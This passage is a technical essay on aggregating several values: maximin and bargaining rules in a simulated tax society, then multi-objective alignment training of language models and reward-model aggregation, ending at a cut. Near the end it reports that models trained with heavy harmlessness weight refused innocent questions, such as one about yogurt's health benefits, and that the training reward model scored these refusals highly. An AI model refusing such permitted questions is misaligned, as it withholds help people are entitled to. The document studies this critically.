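How often this matters depends on how often the lowest scores tie. Diaz wanted to judge search engines by the query they handle worst, and found that 83% of the entries in a 2021 passage-ranking contest tied on that measure. Most systems fail completely on at least one query, so their lowest score is zero. Leximin can still separate them by comparing their other low scores. In the tax society, exact ties are rare, so the two rules will nearly always give the same result.

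### Why the winning scores are often equal

The search for the most compatible norms ended with 0.74 on both values, although its target did not require equal scores. Suppose it had reached a system with 0.70 on equality and 0.85 on fairness, and a small change in the tax rates would raise equality a little and lower fairness a little. The change would raise the lowest score, so the search would not be finished. The same reasoning applies to any unequal pair of scores if such a change is possible. With three or more values, a change raises the lowest score only if it raises every value tied for lowest.

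Small trades are plausible in the tax society because its norms have 12 adjustable numbers. A lottery between systems can also provide small trades. If a designer chose the equality system with 12% probability and the combined-score system otherwise, the expected scores would be about 0.74 on both values, the same as the compatibility-maximising system's. But a society that drew the equality system would still have an expected fairness score of −0.28.

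Where no such trades exist, maximin can lead to unequal scores. If the only options are (5, 5) and (6, 9), it selects (6, 9) because the lowest score is higher, even though the gap is wider. Moulin describes this as a conflict between equality and efficiency, which maximin resolves by allowing an inequality that helps the worse-off person.

Maximin also sets no limit on how much the other values may lose. Moving from the combined-score system to the compatibility-maximising one lowers fairness by nearly five times as much as it raises equality. The move would satisfy maximin even if the ratio were fifty to one, as long as fairness didn't fall below 0.71.

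### Halving the fairness scores

Changing the units of one column can change which option maximin picks, but not which options dominate others. This is what happens to the tax society's scores if the designer halves everything in the fairness column:

| Optimised for | Equality | Fairness, halved | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.34 | −0.295 | −0.295 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
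| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Compatibility | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Maximin now picks the fairness system. The simulated societies are the same as before, and so are all the verdicts about dominance.

A much smaller change, a 5% cut in the fairness scores, is enough to replace the system that Montes and Sierra's rule selects. If the designer multiplies the fairness scores by a constant, the compatibility-maximising system wins only when the constant is above about 0.96. The combined-score system wins between 0.68 and 0.96, and the fairness system wins below 0.68.

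This gives people a reason to distort their scores. Moulin notes that people gain by understating their satisfaction under an egalitarian rule, and by exaggerating it under a rule that maximises the total. People who favour a value have the same incentive when they design its measure. Someone who wants more fairness could propose a measure that gives every system a low fairness score, which is in effect what the halving did.

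Moulin shows that leximin's ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation, however uneven, if the same one is applied to every column. This is also true of maximin. A designer therefore only needs to know whether a given equality score is better or worse than a given fairness score, not whether going from 0.7 to 0.8 is as big an improvement as going from 0.8 to 0.9.

Averaging adds another requirement, which also affects dominance, because an alignment score is an expected grade. If the designer multiplies every grade on a value by the same positive number, or adds the same constant to each, the expected grades change in the same way and the systems keep their order on that value. Other increasing transformations of the grades can reverse that order.

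For example, the equality grade is 1 − 2 × Gini. A designer could use 1 − 2 × Gini² instead. Both formulas always agree about which of two final states is more equal, and both run from −1 to 1. Now compare a system that always ends with a Gini index of 0.3 with one that ends half its runs at 0 and the other half at 0.58:

| System | Average of 1 − 2 × Gini | Average of 1 − 2 × Gini² |
|---|---|---|
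| Always 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Half at 0, half at 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The formulas rank the systems differently on equality. So a claim that one system dominates another on alignment scores depends on a judgement about how much worse a very unequal society is than a moderately unequal one.

### Can a designer defend the scale?

A designer might reply that these rescalings are artificial, because the original scores mean something. Bargaining theorists disagree about whether people's utility numbers do. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes one camp that treats the numbers as meaningless in themselves and another that treats them as concrete amounts, such as how much a person would pay. Moulin thinks it depends on what is being measured. People's distances from a post office are on a common scale, and to a large extent so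 are the amounts of a vitamin they need, but their enjoyment of cake or art is not.

Anybody can calculate a Gini index or count evaders, just as anybody can measure a distance. But two kilometres is the same kind of thing for Ana as for Ben, whereas the tax society's equality and fairness scores measure different things. An equality score of 0.74 means an average Gini index of 0.13, while a fairness score of 0.74 means that an average of 8.7 of the ten evaders end up in the poorest fifth. To use maximin, the designer has to judge these two results equally good. Measuring each result more accurately wouldn't show whether they are.

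Giving both values a range from −1 to 1 doesn't establish it either. Suppose the designer switches to the squared formula for equality, which has the same range, and the Gini index varies little between runs. The equality score then rises from 0.74 to about 0.97 for the compatibility-maximising system and from 0.60 to 0.92 for the fairness system. The systems' lowest scores are now 0.74 and 0.92 respectively, so maximin picks the fairness system, as it did after the halving.

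A more promising defence is to choose reference points that mean something to the people affected. For each value, the designer could set 0 at what the baseline norms already achieve and 1 at the best result that any of the systems achieves. On this scale, the compatibility-maximising system scores 0.66 on equality and 0.88 on fairness, and the combined-score system scores 0.61 and 0.97. The compatibility-maximising system therefore has the higher lowest score, and it still does if 1 stands for a perfect score instead, by 0.61 to 0.56.

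That supports Montes and Sierra's choice better than the shared range does, but it depends on measuring from the baseline, which is poor on fairness (−0.59) and decent on equality (0.34). Three of the optimised systems achieve most of the possible gain in fairness over the baseline, so equality has the lowest score in all three. The compatibility-maximising system wins because it has the most equality of the three. A designer who thinks the baseline has no special standing has no reason to accept this scale.

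### Three bargaining rules

Game theorists have studied rules of this kind in bargaining problems, where everyone gets a fallback unless they all accept the same outcome. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the main rules and the conditions, or axioms, that distinguish them. The standard theory lets the parties agree on lotteries and throw away part of their gains, so the feasible set has no gaps.

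Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed maximising the product of the parties' gains over the fallback. In his example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Leximin would pick a different trade, such as Bill's book, whip and bat for Jack's pen and toy. Bill then gains 8 and Jack gains 6, for a product of 48.

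Nash derived the product rule from four conditions:

- No feasible outcome is better for both people than the chosen one.
- If the problem treats the two people alike, they get equal gains.
- Changing the units in which one person's gains are measured doesn't affect the choice.
- If some options disappear but the chosen one is still available, it remains the choice.

The proof has four steps.

1. Pick units for each person so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1).
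2. No feasible outcome now has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1.
3. Enlarge the feasible set to a square that treats both people alike, with one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. From this square the rule must choose (1, 1), since it is the only outcome with equal gains that no other outcome beats for both people.
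4. Remove the added options. Since (1, 1) is still available, it remains the choice.

Nash's first condition requires only weak Pareto optimality, but the product rule also satisfies the strong version. If every gain is positive, raising one without lowering the others always raises the product.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's condition about disappearing options. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could gain from any agreement that leaves nobody below the fallback, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The egalitarian rule, which gives everyone the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible, comes from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*.

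All three rules treat people alike when the problem does. They differ on other properties:

| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Strong | Strong for two people | Weak |
| A change in one person's units has no effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Losing options that weren't chosen has no effect | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody loses when options are added | No | Only a person for whom nobody else's highest possible gain changes is safe | Yes |

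Kıbrıs shows how units can affect the outcome, using the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The country wants a high tariff on imports from the Union, which wants a low one. If each side's payoff changes in proportion to the tariff and the two scales match, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all set the tariff halfway between the extremes. Doubling the Union's payoff numbers does not change the tariff under the first two rules. The egalitarian rule raises it to two thirds of the way up, because the Union now appears to gain more from any deal. Samet (1985) makes a similar point in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions* about egalitarian rules in more general games, where the weights for comparing people have to come from outside the game.

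In return, the egalitarian rule never makes anyone worse off when new options appear. No rule can guarantee this and also be strongly Pareto optimal on every problem. Suppose Ana can gain up to 5 and Ben up to 8. A strongly Pareto optimal rule must pick (5, 8). If the limits are instead 8 for Ana and 5 for Ben, it must pick (8, 5). If both sets of outcomes become available, along with lotteries between them, and nobody may end up worse off than before, Ana and Ben must each get at least 8. This is impossible because their gains can't add up to more than 13.

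The egalitarian rule avoids the contradiction by picking (5, 5) from each of the smaller sets and (6.5, 6.5) from the larger one. This wastes three points in each smaller set, because one person could have gained them without the other losing any. Leximin doesn't waste them, so it can't offer the same guarantee. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) rescales each person's gains and then applies leximin, which gives an efficient version of a different rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, for any number of people.

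The egalitarian rule also suits negotiations that proceed in stages. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a condition from Kalai's work under which the parties can first agree on part of what is available, then use that agreement as the fallback when they bargain over the rest. The outcome is the same as if they had negotiated over everything at once.

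### The rules applied to the tax society

Values don't bargain, so a designer who wants to use these rules has to supply the fallback. With the baseline norms in that role, the four optimised systems compare like this:

| Optimised for | Gain in equality | Gain in fairness | Product of gains | Lower gain | Lower share of the highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.189 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
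| Fairness | 0.26 | 1.52 | 0.395 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Combined score | 0.37 | 1.47 | 0.544 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Compatibility | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.532 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Nash's rule picks the combined-score system by 0.544 to 0.532, a margin small enough that rounding in the scores could account for it. Few options on a fixed menu give exactly equal gains, so the natural version of the egalitarian rule picks the option whose lower gain is highest. That option is the compatibility-maximising system, which the corresponding version of Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also picks.

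Halving the fairness scores halves every product, so Nash's choice doesn't change. The egalitarian choice doesn't change either, because the gains in fairness are so large that equality is still the lower gain in the leading systems. Dividing the fairness scores by four does change the egalitarian choice, because the compatibility-maximising system's lower gain is then 0.33, below the combined-score system's 0.37.

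Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule depends on the highest possible gain on each value, so removing the equality system would change the rule's choice, even though that system was never a serious contender. Only the equality system achieves the gain of 0.61 in equality. Without it, the highest gain in equality would be 0.40. The combined-score system would then get at least 93% of the highest gain on each value, while the compatibility-maximising system would get only 88% on fairness, so the rule would switch to the combined-score system.

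The egalitarian guarantee that new options leave nobody worse off also fails on this menu. Without the compatibility-maximising system, the rule picks the combined-score one, which has 0.88 on fairness. When the compatibility-maximising system is added, the rule picks it instead, and fairness drops to 0.74. Kalai's guarantee relies on a feasible set without gaps, where the rule can always equalise the gains. On a fixed menu, the rule guarantees only that new options won't reduce the lowest gain.

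### Writing for the least satisfied participant

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the egalitarian idea to a language model that writes a single statement for a group. Participants give their opinions on a question, such as whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. The aim is a statement that the least satisfied participant likes as much as possible.

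Each participant's score comes from a language model that has the participant's opinion in its instructions. A statement is supposed to suit the participant better if its wording is more probable under that model. The usual measure is perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) a typical probability of one in four. Blair and Larson judge a statement by its highest perplexity for any participant, so minimising that number is a form of maximin.

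They compared five ways of producing a statement. Two of them search for a good worst case while the text is being written:

- **Beam search** extends several drafts by one token at a time and keeps the four whose worst score is best.
- **Lookahead** tries out continuations of up to four tokens before it commits to the next one.
- **Best of four** writes four complete statements and keeps the one with the best worst score.
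- **The prompted Habermas Machine** follows Google DeepMind's procedure for group statements, with four candidates and one round of critiques.
- **The original Habermas Machine** supplies the statement that DeepMind's own, much larger model wrote.

The test used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data and three random seeds for each method. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the new statements and did all the scoring.

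| Method | Average perplexity for the worst-served participant |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

Beam search also led in a single run with 41 participants from Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county, where it scored 3.29 against 6.17 for the best of four.

These results show that the search is good at improving the score it optimises. They are weaker evidence that participants would be happier, because the same model guided the search and judged the results. Blair and Larson also had another small model, Gemma 2 9B, write statements on five questions. By Gemma's own scores, picking the best of 50 complete statements did slightly better than beam search (7.43 against 7.84, where lower is better). When Llama did the scoring, the gap widened to 7.58 against 10.16,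 and even the best of five beat beam search. A third model, GPT-4.1, ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant. The average worst rank was 3.33 for the best of 50 and 5.07 for beam search, where 1 would be ideal.

The common-scale problem is milder here than in the tax society, because the same model takes the same measurement for every column. But equal perplexity may not mean equal agreement. In a separate check, 42 people wrote down their views on abortion and rated five statements. The model's scores matched their ratings better when it was given more of what each person had written, but even with the full text the correlation was fairly low. A participant with a vague opinion and one with a specific opinion might get the same score for a statement that only one of them would sign.

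An exact maximin statement would be weakly Pareto optimal, but beam search doesn't guarantee this because it discards most drafts early and may lose the best one. For cases where a random choice is acceptable, Blair and Larson instead use Nash's product to choose a lottery over statements. They prove that if a group of participants controlled its proportional share of the probability, such as a third of the lottery for a third of the participants, it could not use that share to make one member better off without making another worse off.

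## Training one model on several objectives

Unlike beam search, which looks for a good statement from a fixed model, training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Nobody can list every model that training might produce and compare them all. Each training step also moves the parameters in a single direction, so a developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless has to combine the two scores. The most common way is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

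### Weighted sums

Suppose all the weights are positive and option x has the highest weighted sum. If some option y dominated x, it would score at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Since every weight is positive, y's weighted sum would then be higher than x's, which is impossible. So x is Pareto optimal.

The argument fails if a column has a weight of zero, because y might be better only in that column. If the workshop's owner puts all the weight on safety, E (7, 1, 2) and F (7, 9, 8) tie for first, although F dominates E. Any winner is still weakly Pareto optimal, because an option that beat it on every value would have a higher weighted total. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives both results for language models.

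Some Pareto-optimal options don't have the highest weighted sum of scores under any weights. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. All three are Pareto-optimal. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the first two options have weighted sums of 10w and 10(1 − w), so at least one of them reaches 5, while the third always gets 4. The third option loses because, on a graph of the scores, it lies below the straight line between the other two.

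A coin toss between the extreme options would average (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). So if such lotteries are available and the designer judges options by their averages, the designer loses nothing by using weighted sums here. Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums can reach the whole front if models can be mixed freely, but they consider this an idealisation for a single model.

Among the four optimised tax systems, the winner depends on equality's share of the weight, with the rest going to fairness:

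| Weight on equality | Winning system |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.31 | Fairness |
| 0.31 to 0.824 | Combined score |
| 0.824 to 0.829 | Compatibility |
| Above 0.829 | Equality |

The compatibility-maximising system never leads by as much as 0.001, so rounding in the scores could account for the whole range of weights where it leads. A designer who tried the weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would get the fairness system four times, the combined-score system five times and the equality system twice, but never the compatibility-maximising one. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis, which showed that evenly spread weights can produce very unevenly spread Pareto-optimal points.

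### The Chebyshev method

The Chebyshev method can find options that weighted sums miss. The designer picks a reference point z that is at least as high as the best available score on each value. Option x has a weighted shortfall of wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ) on value i, and the method picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a reference point of (10, 10) and equal weights, each extreme option falls 10 short on one value. The middle option falls only 6 short on both, so the method picks it.

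If all the weights are positive, the guarantee is the same as for maximin. The winner is weakly Pareto optimal, and it is strongly Pareto optimal if no other option ties with it. If (4, 6) were also available, it would tie with (4, 4) because the largest shortfall is 6 for both, even though (4, 6) dominates (4, 4).

Any weakly Pareto-optimal option x has the smallest maximum weighted shortfall, possibly tied, under some choice of weights. If the reference point z is above every available score and each weight is 1/(zᵢ − xᵢ), then all of x's weighted shortfalls equal 1. An option whose largest weighted shortfall was below 1 would have to score higher than x on every value, which is impossible because x is weakly Pareto-optimal.

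In the tax society, with a reference point of (1, 1), any weight on equality between about 0.47 and 0.83 selects the compatibility-maximising system. Equal weights give the same choice as maximin, so they require the same common scale.

The largest shortfall can switch suddenly from one value to another, which makes it awkward to use in training. Lin, Zhang and colleagues studied a smooth version that replaces the maximum with an approximation that changes gradually.

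### Finding a step that improves everything

Other methods choose new weights at every training step. Each objective has a loss, a number that training is meant to lower. The gradient of loss i, written gᵢ, lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. A small step in the direction opposite to d lowers loss i if the dot product gᵢ · d, the sum of the products of matching entries, is positive.

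A setting of the parameters is Pareto stationary if no direction d makes gᵢ · d positive for every objective i. This holds exactly when some weighted average of the gradients gᵢ is zero, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the same property "Pareto critical".

In *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, Huang and Chen (2026) look for a step s that improves every objective. They minimise the largest of the products gᵢ · s plus half the squared length of s, which keeps the step from growing without limit. The largest product is the highest weighted average of the products, so the problem becomes one of minimising over the step and maximising over the weights λᵢ. For any given weights, the best step is −Σλᵢgᵢ, which gives a value of −½|Σλᵢgᵢ|². Maximising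 this value over the weights means minimising |Σλᵢgᵢ|², so the result is the minimum-norm combination of the gradients.

Call this shortest combination g. It either lowers every loss or is zero:

1. Moving a small fraction t of the way from g to gᵢ gives another weighted average of the gradients, g + t(gᵢ − g).
2. Its squared length is |g|² + 2t g · (gᵢ − g) + t²|gᵢ − g|².
3. For very small t, the last term is negligible. If g · (gᵢ − g) were negative, the new average would be shorter than g, which is impossible. So gᵢ · g ≥ |g|².
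4. If g is not zero, gᵢ · g is positive for every objective, and a small enough step against g lowers every loss.
5. If g is zero, the weighted average of the products gᵢ · d is zero for any direction d. The products can't all be positive, so the method stops.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for the first loss and (−2, 1) for the second. Their plain average is (−0.5, 0.5), and a step against it lowers the second loss at a rate of 1.5 but raises the first at a rate of 0.5. The minimum-norm combination, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, is (0.1, 0.3). A step against it lowers both losses, but only at a rate of 0.1 each.

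### Stopping short of Pareto optimality

Suppose the two losses are x² and (y − 1)², and training has reached x = 0, y = 0. The gradients there are (0, 0) and (0, −2). Their weighted sum is zero when all the weight is on the first, so the point is Pareto stationary and the minimum-norm method stops. But raising y to 1 would cut the second loss from 1 to 0 without changing the first.

The first loss is already at its minimum, so no alternative is better than this point on both objectives. The point is weakly Pareto optimal but not strongly Pareto optimal. Even when every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), stationarity guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, because a stationary point minimises a weighted sum of the losses in which some weights may be zero.

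Language models don't have convex losses, and without convexity a stationary point may fail the weak test too. For example, suppose two objectives have the same loss function, with a shallow minimum in one place and a deeper one elsewhere. The shallow minimum is a stationary point, but the deeper one is better for both objectives.

### PAMA

In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) adapted the minimum-norm idea to use little enough computation for language models. Comparing every pair of gradients takes a number of operations proportional to the number of parameters times the square of the number of objectives. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, that is about a trillion operations per step, while their algorithm, PAMA, chooses the weights in about ten operations.

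1. The model writes a response, and a reward function scores it on each objective.
2. PAMA estimates an advantage for each objective, meaning how much better than expected the model's choice turned out to be.
3. It replaces negative advantages with zero.
4. It combines the advantages instead of the gradients. The squared length of the combined gradient is at most the squared weighted sum of the advantages times a factor that doesn't depend on the weights, so PAMA minimises that sum.

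For a single choice of word, the answer to step 4 is the smallest advantage, so a word with advantages of 3 and 1 counts as 1. But a word that helps one objective and hurts the other counts as 0, so training doesn't encourage it.

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, a cheaper approximation to the minimum-norm method. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 125 million parameters, to write long, positive film reviews. They also trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to give long, harmless answers. These are the average rewards on test prompts:

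| Model and objective | MGDA-UB | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| Llama 2, harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

PAMA beats both alternatives on both objectives for GPT-2. For Llama 2, the methods rank in opposite orders on length and harmlessness, so none dominates another. He and Maghsudi still say that PAMA consistently outperforms the others. They also report gains in humour and length for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training curves for the smallest model average eight runs, while those for the two larger models come from one run each.

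He and Maghsudi also describe the guarantee in different ways. In the abstract, they say that PAMA will end at a Pareto stationary point, which they take to mean that no objective can improve without another getting worse. That describes Pareto optimality. In the formal section, they define stationarity by a combined gradient of zero and explain that no direction improves all objectives at once. The point (0, 0) in the example above meets the formal definition but not the abstract's description, since the second loss can fall without the first rising. The theorem uses the formal definition, so it doesn't establish the claim in the abstract. In an appendix, they correctly call stationarity a necessary condition for Pareto optimality and add that other gradient methods guarantee no more than stationarity.

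The older gradient methods had been considered infeasible for large language models, but Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, ran three of them on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They divided the parameters into blocks and combined the gradients one block at a time, so that no computer had to hold a full gradient for every objective. The objectives were performance in eight languages. Across four models, average scores in those languages were 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than with ordinary training.

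The minimum-norm method gets stuck more easily when it works in blocks. Suppose the gradients of two losses are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and each parameter is its own block. In each block, one gradient is positive and the other negative, so some weighted average of them is zero and the method stops. A step in the direction (−1, −1) would lower both losses, but finding it requires considering both blocks together.

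### The definition in VC-Soup

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, train a separate model for each value and then merge the models by averaging their parameters in various proportions. Merging works poorly if the models' parameters have moved in conflicting directions, so Xu and colleagues first remove training examples on which the values disagree. Each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. For each value, they subtract the rejected response's reward from the preferred response's, using rewards rescaled to a common spread. An example's consistency is the cosine similarity between the vector of these gaps and a vector of ones. With two values, gaps of (1, 1) score 1, gaps of (1, 0) score 0.71 and gaps of (1, −1) score 0. A threshold just above 0.71 keeps only the examples in which the preferred response is better on both values.

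They then test the merged models on a small validation set and keep the Pareto-optimal ones. They describe a model as Pareto optimal if no other model can "improve performance on all values". Read literally, that is the weak test, though the formula that follows it is the strong one.

A merged model that ties with another on harmlessness but scores lower on helpfulness would pass the test as the sentence states it and fail the test as the formula states it. Average rewards rarely tie exactly, so the choice of test probably has little effect on which models pass. Under either test, the models that pass are undominated only among the merges that Xu and colleagues tried.

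### Accepting a loss on one objective

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li et al., 2026) objects that training can stall if no objective is ever allowed to get worse. A model may reach a point where the objectives' gradients cancel out, even though a much better model lies beyond a "valley" where one objective must temporarily get worse. Neither a fixed weighted sum nor a minimum-norm method will cross this valley.

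Their remedy, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, temporarily plays down an objective's complaints. If a word has a negative advantage for one objective and the others gain from it overall, the method multiplies the negative advantage by

2 / (1 + e^(S/τ))

Here S is the others' weighted gain and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the multiplier falls as that gain grows. Suppose two equally weighted objectives have advantages of 1 and −1. A plain weighted sum gives 0, so training doesn't make the word more likely. With a temperature of 0.5, the multiplier on the second objective's advantage is about 0.24, and the combined advantage is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.38. Training then makes the model more likely to use the word, which worsens its performance on the second objective.

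Tan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the responses from 0 to 10. Their method averaged 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, against 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO, which is based on the minimum-norm step. Given the spread of grades across 500 test prompts, the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain these gaps, but the spread doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

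When Tan and colleagues removed the leniency, training levelled off at lower rewards. This fits their account of valleys but doesn't confirm it, because reducing penalties also changes what the training rewards. They prove that a lenient step out of a stalemate is an improvement, but the proof assumes that the weighted total curves upwards in the direction the majority favours, which is close to assuming that an improvement exists.

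Their definition of a trap also includes some Pareto optimal points. For example, with equally weighted losses of (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², the gradients cancel at x = 0. Each objective could gain substantially at the other's expense, so the point counts as a trap. But any move from x = 0 raises one of the losses, so the point is Pareto optimal.

Leniency removes the guarantee that no objective gets worse during training. With three objectives, gains in helpfulness and humour can outweigh a loss in harmlessness, and a loss meant to be temporary may last. The proof that leniency eventually fades assumes that advantages shrink as training stabilises, and Tan and colleagues concede that leniency might stay active for long periods when training is noisy.

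The temperature also needs tuning. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the two rewards added up to 2.72 at a temperature of 0.05 and 1.77 at 5. The lowest total, 1.66, was at 0.5, the default listed in the paper.

Chen and colleagues also find minimum-norm methods too conservative, and add that these methods may stop at a point that ignores the user's priorities. Their method starts from the gradient weighted by the user's weights and adjusts it, within a set distance, to help the objective that would otherwise do worst. To keep the adjustment from overriding the user's priorities, the method limits each objective's weight in the adjustment to the weight the user gave it.

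The method settles only at critical points of the user's own weighted sum, where the gradient of that sum is zero. In the earlier example, it doesn't settle at (0, 0) if both weights are positive. The loss (y − 1)² still has a slope there, so the weighted gradient isn't zero. The method could still settle at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point of the sum.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on 92,858 pairs of summaries, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. When quality had 80% of the weight, all three methods they compared improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's quality score, but only theirs also improved brevity. The results for safety were less clear. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weight in training, it chose their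 models' answers between 47% and 71% of the time, and the rate was below 50% in three of the eight comparisons.

### How much of the front one model can cover

These methods all produce either a model with one trade-off or a set of models to choose from. Training a separate model for each of eleven weightings takes eleven runs. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues presented MAESTRO, which trains a single model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

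During training, MAESTRO draws the weights at random and rewards the model with the resulting weighted sum. It keeps adjusting the odds so that weightings on which the model currently does badly come up more often. This applies maximin to weightings. Fixed odds are less reliable. Of the three sets that Lee and colleagues tried, the one favouring balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

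They compared the methods by hypervolume, for which higher is better. All of them used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the figures average five seeds:

| Method | How it gets different trade-offs | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Merges models | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | Merges models | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
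| Rewards-in-Context | States target rewards in the prompt | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | Builds the weights into the model's layers | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | States weights in the prompt | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO clearly leads on the first two tasks and is level with Bone Soups on the third. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest weighted score across the eleven weightings was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next best method. Training it took 8.95 GPU-hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models, and its front was at least as good as theirs. In principle, a model trained for one weighting should do at least as well on it as a model that handles all of them, so where MAESTRO did better, the separate models must have fallen short of the true front.

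A model trained to trade harmlessness against helpfulness could also trade humour against helpfulness with only a change of prompt. Its results covered most of a Pareto front, while the same prompts barely affected a model without this training.

MAESTRO rewards weighted sums, so it is trained to find only the part of the front that weighted sums can reach. It would miss an option like (4, 4) in the earlier example whatever weights the user typed. Lee and colleagues also tested no more than three objectives at once, and the number of examples needed to represent a front grows quickly with each added objective.

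The extreme settings give one objective a weight of zero, so they guarantee only that no alternative is better on every objective. When the prompt put all the weight on helpfulness, the model answered a question about which animals one could hunt for fun by listing deer, ducks and others. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied only that it couldn't answer.

Some refusals had a different cause. On one of the two dialogue datasets, models trained by every method refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had most of the weight. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second one not used in training penalised them. A model can therefore be on the measured front because it refuses innocent questions.

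## Reward models that contradict a unanimous preference

When a developer fits one reward model to the comparisons of several people or principles, the model can give the response they all prefer a lower reward than the alternative. This can happen even if the data include every comparison, none of the comparisons is mistaken, and training finds the best possible fit.

### Principles as voters

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues treat each annotator as a voter who ranks the responses. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy apply the same mathematics to principles instead of annotators. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model compares pairs of responses under written principles, so helpfulness can be one voter and harmlessness another.

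Each response is a point x, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it. Each voter is a direction v and scores a response by the dot product v · x. The reward model has the same form, r(x) = θ · x, with θ set by training. Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice. It assumes that a principle such as harmlessness corresponds to a single direction in the space of these points, which Hollender and Kraiczy describe as a simplification.

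Training uses the voters' preferences but not their scores. For each voter who prefers a to b, the usual method adds a penalty of

ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

and looks for the θ with the smallest total penalty. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, which corresponds to the usual formula for predicting which response a person prefers.

Both papers require a to get a higher reward than b if every voter prefers a to b. They call this "Pareto optimality", but it is the weak Pareto principle. The strong principle would require nothing more here, because both papers assume that no voter is indifferent between two responses.

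### What goes wrong when responses share parameters

If training could set each response's reward separately, the Bradley–Terry loss would satisfy the principle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the loss would then rank responses by Borda score, which is a response's chance of winning a comparison against a randomly drawn rival. If every voter prefers a to b, then for each voter a beats b and everything that b beats, so a has the higher Borda score and gets the higher reward.

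A reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it can't store a separate score for each response. Changing θ to fix one comparison changes the others too. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward can then violate the principle under any loss that can go below its value at equal rewards and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. These include the Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge losses, which are all common choices.

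### A counterexample with four responses

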